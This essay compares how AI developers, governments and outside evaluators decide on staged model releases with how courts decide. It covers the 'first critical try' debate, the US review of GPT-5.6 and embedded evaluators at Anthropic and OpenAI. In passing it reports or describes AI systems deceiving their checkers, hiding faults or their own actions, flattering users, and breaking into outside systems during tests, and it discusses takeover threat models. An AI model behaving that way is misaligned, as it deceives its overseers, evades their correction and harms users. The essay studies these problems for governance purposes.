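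Courts also make mistakes that they can't undo, so before they act they usually ask whether the harm could be repaired. In the United States, someone who wants a court to block a policy while a case continues has to show that she is likely to suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. A developer can likewise sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. During a trial, the waiver assistant could decide by itself where a refund would fix a mistake, while staff approved any letter to a credit agency. This reduces the harm when a correction comes late, but it depends on somebody knowing in advance which actions are irreversible.

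### The objection from unrecoverable failure

In all these examples, somebody survives the failure and is in a position to respond. Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to correct it. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that people have to get such a system right on the "first critical try". As an objection to staged release, the argument has four premises:

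1. Developers will at some point run a system that could kill or permanently overpower humanity if its goals were wrong.
2. If that happened, nobody could study the mistake and try again.
3. Developers must therefore rely on what they learned from weaker systems, whose failures people survive.
4. What they learned will miss, or fail to fix, at least one fatal fault in the stronger system.

If all four are true, releasing the system in stages will not make it safe. A canary release may even be useless, because a system that could overpower everyone might need to run only once to do so.

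Much of the dispute is about the fourth premise, for which Yudkowsky gives several reasons. A more capable system has new options, so it can fail in new ways. A problem that developers have suppressed may return. Above all, a system may learn to behave well in order to deceive the people checking it, after which they can learn little from its good behaviour. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the problems would appear only after this kind of deception does. The guess assumes ignorance of the real order in which problems appear, and the figure should not carry much weight.

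Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they predicted all the problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the stronger system. He doubts they will do all three.

Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden jump in ability. Engineers usually improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, which fails whenever they can't see the problem. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and customers have the same trouble as before. In his view, training a model on human approval has the same problem, because it fixes some faults but teaches the model to make others less visible.

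In another of his examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. A company that tried the generator in 1,000 homes would get good reports from all of them, and the danger would become obvious only once the plans were public.

### Learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that there may be a critical try and that AI could permanently disempower humanity, but he argues that people can learn useful things before then. They can reproduce the failures they fear, including deception, on a small scale and test remedies. Solving deception early would also let them study problems that deception would otherwise hide.

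Christiano also expects AI systems to become more capable in steps, with slightly less impressive inventions coming before any that would let a system overpower humanity. Training rewards impressive work, so it should select against systems that hide what they can do. Developers would then keep training and checking their models as ability rises, and would not need to make a single leap from safe to dangerous systems.

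OpenAI justifies releasing models in stages with the same view. It used to think very capable AI would arrive at a single moment that people could only practise for. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It adds that these lessons are useful but not definitive.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that continuous progress can still be very fast. OpenAI itself expects that within a few years AI will start to change the world more than the last five centuries did. No one knows how large the gap is between the level of ability at which AI could solve the safety problem and the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. If the gap is small, a company's AI may pass both levels between one review and the next.

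A reader of Wentworth's essay argued that a sudden jump allows no tries, while gradual growth allows a limited number before a deadline, and the problem keeps changing as the systems improve. Wentworth agreed. Suppose that a future system would have ten possible fatal faults, that each earlier release has a 30% chance of exposing each one, and that developers permanently fix every fault they find. The chance that they have fixed all ten is 16% after five releases, 75% after ten and 99% after 20. In this example, slowing down and learning more from each release would greatly improve the chance of fixing every fault.

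But if even one of the ten faults cannot appear in a weaker system, and nobody finds it by other means, the chance of finding all ten is zero after any number of releases. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether each fatal fault has a milder form that appears earlier, and whether a remedy for the milder form still works later. Gradual growth makes both more likely but does not guarantee them.

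*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later essay supporting the objection, answers several critics. It quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that people still learn from failures that don't destroy them, and the researcher Sam Marks, who expects AI systems to attempt deception before they are good at it. It responds with the example of Mars Observer, a NASA spacecraft that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Engineers had learned a great deal from earlier missions, and without them the spacecraft might have failed sooner, but they had not learned enough to get it into orbit.

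The example shows that experience can fall short, but not how often. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which discusses a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, criticizes the book for describing reactors and spacecraft that had accidents but not the many that worked. The reviewer also sees nothing in experience with AI so far to suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. A reply to the review says that people must still apply lessons from failures they can observe to one that would kill them, even if the change from one to the other is gradual. This is correct, but engineers do sometimes succeed in applying lessons to conditions very different from those in which they learned them.

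The record since 2022 somewhat supports Christiano. Models have shown milder forms of several feared behaviours while people could still correct them. For example, Anthropic caught early versions of Claude Mythos Preview hiding what they had done. OpenAI's tests based on real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use. If developers had not seen such behaviour until it was dangerous, the objection would be much stronger.

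The July breach supports both sides. It was a serious failure that people survived and learned from, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot", but it also followed earlier warnings that did not stop the tests. Christiano had allowed for this. He expected that companies could build valuable products without solving the safety problem, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder as a scientific problem.

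The objection shows that a developer who cannot rule out an unrecoverable failure should not rely on a rollback to deal with it. It does not show that such a failure is likely, or that staged release is useless for current systems. The developer would need evidence of safety before first running the system with the access it would need to do the damage. OpenAI says that it may test some future models only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that a model has developed while keeping the model itself back. Releasing only the tools could keep a dangerous model from the public, but somebody inside the company would still have to run it.

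## Who decides to widen access

At the 25% step of the waiver company's plan, a manager from outside the team can stop the new version. Suppose she reads 200 decisions, finds three freelancers who were wrongly refused a waiver, and has until Friday to decide whether to widen access. Her employer keeps the fees when a waiver is refused. Nobody represents the freelancers when she decides, and she doesn't have to explain her decision to anyone outside the company. If she goes ahead, the customers affected can't appeal her decision, and whoever reviews the next version may never hear about the three wrong refusals.

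A judge in the freelancer's case would have no stake in the fee. She would hear both sides and publish her reasons. A higher court could reverse her, and her ruling could bind later judges. Developers have partial substitutes for these safeguards, and since the summer of 2026 governments and outside evaluators have begun to provide others.

### Reviewers and judges

American federal judges serve for life, Congress cannot cut their pay, and they must withdraw from cases where they have a financial interest. The people who approve an AI release usually work for the developer and often own shares in it. For instance, after the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's research leaders considered a recommendation from the company's own staff.

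The standards usually come from the developers too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks. Many of these set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that prominent AI companies largely defined these thresholds themselves. A company can therefore write the rule, decide whether its own model meets it, and amend it afterwards. A reviewer who doesn't report to the product team is still useful because she can refuse without stopping her own project, but she depends on the same revenue as the product team.

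Courts also hear from the side that stands to lose. The nearest thing in a release review is a red team, which attacks the model to find its weaknesses. Red teams are good at showing that faults exist, but they don't usually argue that a known amount of harm is too much for the people who will suffer it. The waiver company could ask its head of complaints to argue for stopping at 5%, using the files of ten refused freelancers, and have someone from the assistant's team reply. This would take an afternoon, though the freelancers still wouldn't know about the meeting.

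System cards are the closest that developers come to written judgments. In its April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained why it had opened the model to its staff and admitted that the review had missed the worst behaviour. Most courts are less candid about their own errors. But judges have to address the losing side's arguments, and those who disagree with the ruling can publish a dissent, as Justice Sotomayor did in *CASA*. The developer alone writes the system card and usually publishes it with the release, when it is too late for readers to object. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but the public learned of them only after the rollback. Developers also choose what to cover, and some of Anthropic's later cards had no section on a review before internal use.

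Published incident reviews tend to be more candid, because the harm is already known, and some include something like a court order. At the end of August 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic said it had paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. However, Anthropic set the criteria, and according to Gizmodo it did not specify when the external tests would resume, whereas in court the other side could have asked for a date.

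Developers have little that resembles an appeal in court. The freelancer can contest her fee but not the decision to give everyone the new version. If someone stops a product team's release, the team can usually take the matter to a more senior manager, so appeals inside a company mostly favour release.

The nearest thing to precedent is a test that a developer makes mandatory after an incident, such as the sycophancy checks that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o incident to run before each launch. Such a test has one advantage over precedent, which is that it runs on every release and doesn't depend on a lawyer noticing that an old case is relevant. But it preserves less of what was learned from the incident. A judge can extend the reasons given in a ruling on bicycles to a later case about roller skates, whereas a test for flattery consists of examples of flattery, so a model that harmed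 users' judgment in some other way could pass it.

A test also binds only the company that adopts it, and only for as long as the company chooses. A single appeal ruling binds every lower court in its region, but if eight developers each have to make the same mistake before adding the test, users suffer it eight times. A judge is expected to explain a departure from precedent, while a developer can drop a test or lower its pass mark without telling anyone.

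### The government's review of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government took over part of the decision to widen access. On 2 June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. PPC Land describes the order as a reversal of Trump's decision 17 months earlier to revoke President Biden's order on AI.

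Press accounts differ on when the 30 days fall. *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, puts them before release to trusted partners. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, puts them before public release. Several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency, share the testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order when Trump signed it. Ten days later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5.

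OpenAI was then preparing to launch GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. It showed officials its plans and what the models could do, and Sam Altman spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 24 June. Two days later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the models only to a small group of trusted partners. There were about 20 partners, which OpenAI did not name.

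It is not entirely clear who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved them, and Altman's complaint suggests the same. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

OpenAI accepted a phased release but objected to government control of access becoming the long-term default, because that would keep the best tools from developers, businesses, security specialists and foreign partners. It went along with the preview as a short-term step towards a "repeatable process" for later models. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version, was better at helping people find and fix security flaws than at carrying out attacks, and stayed below the highest risk threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. Outlook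 Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* reports that the company had run automated attempts to break its safeguards for more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on one type of AI chip. But OpenAI acknowledged that people might combine Sol with other tools in ways it had not foreseen, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the department had cleared a wide release. OpenAI had already begun to expand the preview worldwide. The general release (Quartz, 2026) began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview was announced.

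The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* describes the review as a move towards case-by-case federal examination, in which Washington negotiates with individual firms instead of applying fixed rules. Courts also decide case by case, but their narrow rulings are useful to others because judges explain them. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential two months after GPT-5.6's release. Without a published standard, other developers could not work out how GPT-5.6 had passed, and the public could not tell whether the extra tests had settled a real doubt or officials had simply given way.

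The government did not depend on OpenAI's profits, and its testers could look for faults that the company would prefer not to find. But it was less clearly neutral between companies, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing over the designation. A judge in an open dispute with one of the parties would normally have to withdraw from the case.

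As for an appeal, the framework was voluntary, so OpenAI could in theory have released the model anyway, but it had good reason not to after what had happened to Fable 5 two weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's pause and its 14-day wait

By the autumn, Anthropic was holding back some of its models without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay of 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it could improve the filters that block misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the filters were not yet at the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

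Amodei also announced a waiting period. For 14 days after finishing a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Anthropic calls it an experiment. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it.

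Such a wait could slow a company's research. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. During a 14-day wait, the company does work at the old speed that would have taken 9.3 days with the new model, so it loses nearly five days per model. A 75-day wait would lose 25 days per model. The loss grows with the size of the improvement, and so does the amount people have to check.

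Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of all this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). These are its median estimates:

| Measure | Milestone | Postponed by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
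| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI does nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | AI does nearly all office work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay gives everyone else only an estimated two or three extra days, mainly because Anthropic's staff keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the training run starts later but from a better position. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate makes the effect slightly too small, and describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. The delay still has some use, because Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic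 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, objects instead that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough and which work counts as safety research rather than capabilities research. The blog found no promise to publish a log of which work used the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks before the essay, so the products already on sale were not affected.

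The same blog gives one reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had mentioned it in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is weak support for the exact dates, but better than a company's word alone. The blog also quotes Amodei's statement in his essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which applies to the 14 days as well as to the industry.

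### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic responds to doubts of this kind mainly by giving outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were getting access like that of employees. Six of them received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

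METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators have weaker terms; SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

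The arrangement has already produced a finding that outsiders could not have reached alone. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that help from AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But Tech Trenches says Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the support for an independent conclusion on trust, as the public does when a court hears secret evidence.

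Anthropic compares METR's staff to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. The criticism is fair if METR has to certify the whole company, but it matters less for narrow questions, such as whether anyone used a new model for capabilities work during its first 14 days. If Anthropic logs that use, one evaluator could check a sample of the records in a few days.

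OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Having outsiders try to disprove stated claims is about as close as any developer has come to having somebody argue the other side.

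Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo, like METR, may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

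Under the published terms, METR can criticise a release but cannot stop one. It reports to the public, whereas a bank inspector who finds a serious problem reports to a regulator with power over the bank.

### Duties in law and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on what happens after a release. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for collecting and analysing evidence of how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident. The report is due at the latest 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days if somebody has died, or two days for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't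 yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Articles 72 and 73 will have little practical effect until those dates. Under separate rules, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

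The waiver assistant would probably fall outside all of these rules. Deciding on a late fee is not obviously a high-risk use, and a wrongly charged £20 is not a serious incident. The deadlines also run from the day the provider learns of an incident, so they do not shorten the time it takes to notice one.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external evaluator, and board oversight.

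The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists those that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

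Here is what each arrangement supplies of the things a court has.

| Arrangement | Independent decider | Opposing side | Published reasons | Appeal | Binding lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of GPT-5.6 | Independent of OpenAI | Government testers | No public standard | No formal route | None known |
| METR at Anthropic | Independent, but has no power to decide | In part | Yes, with removals | None | None |
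| EU AI Act | Public authorities, mostly after release | People can complain to an authority | Authorities give the provider reasons for an order | The provider can go to court | An order binds that provider |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires, and its board | None | None in the December commitments | None | Minimum standards that each company sets |

Mowshowitz doubts that audits and risk reports will restrain a company that wants to get round them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 law and kept a separate policy. An auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed its framework without judging whether the framework was adequate.

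Amodei's essay goes further than the accord. It proposes letting government block both releases and internal training when the risk to the public is unacceptable, under "a well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. That is probably right, and such calls are also unavoidable in most cases that reach a court of appeal. Even then, a fixed process makes somebody answer the other side's argument in writing.

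A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. As Tech Trenches describes it, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The process would have had an independent decision-maker, two sides, written reasons and presumably an appeal. But it would have applied only to an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars of damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so it would not have covered a model that gave thousands of people slightly bad advice.

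### What competition does to the decision

Reviewers decide under competitive pressure. When the waiver company's manager hesitates on Friday, someone may tell her that a competitor already has a better assistant.

A company might release early even if it would prefer to wait. Suppose a month's delay would save each of two rival developers £500,000 in compensation. A developer that waited alone would lose £2 million in sales to the other, so it releases. If both waited, each would lose only £200,000 and come out £300,000 ahead. Each would accept a rule that bound both, but neither will wait alone. This is the usual argument for a legal waiting period. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter calling for the ability to deliberately slow frontier AI development. Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed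 it.

There is evidence that developers face commercial pressure to widen access. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. The company's listing documents warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, its former board member Helen Toner called this a good sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted.

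These same cases show that companies do sometimes wait. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also push standards up, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. The pledges on embedded evaluators fit this account reasonably well, since Altman made his in response to Anthropic's. The gap between his pledge and the terms OpenAI later offered suggests that a rival may copy the announcement more fully than the practice.

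Investors did not punish Anthropic for the November delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. But a major share index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was a response to the delay.

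A legally required wait would ease the competitive pressure between American companies but would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. A single 90-day wait is shorter than that lead, but waits on successive models could use it up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and concludes that this probably requires an agreement with China.
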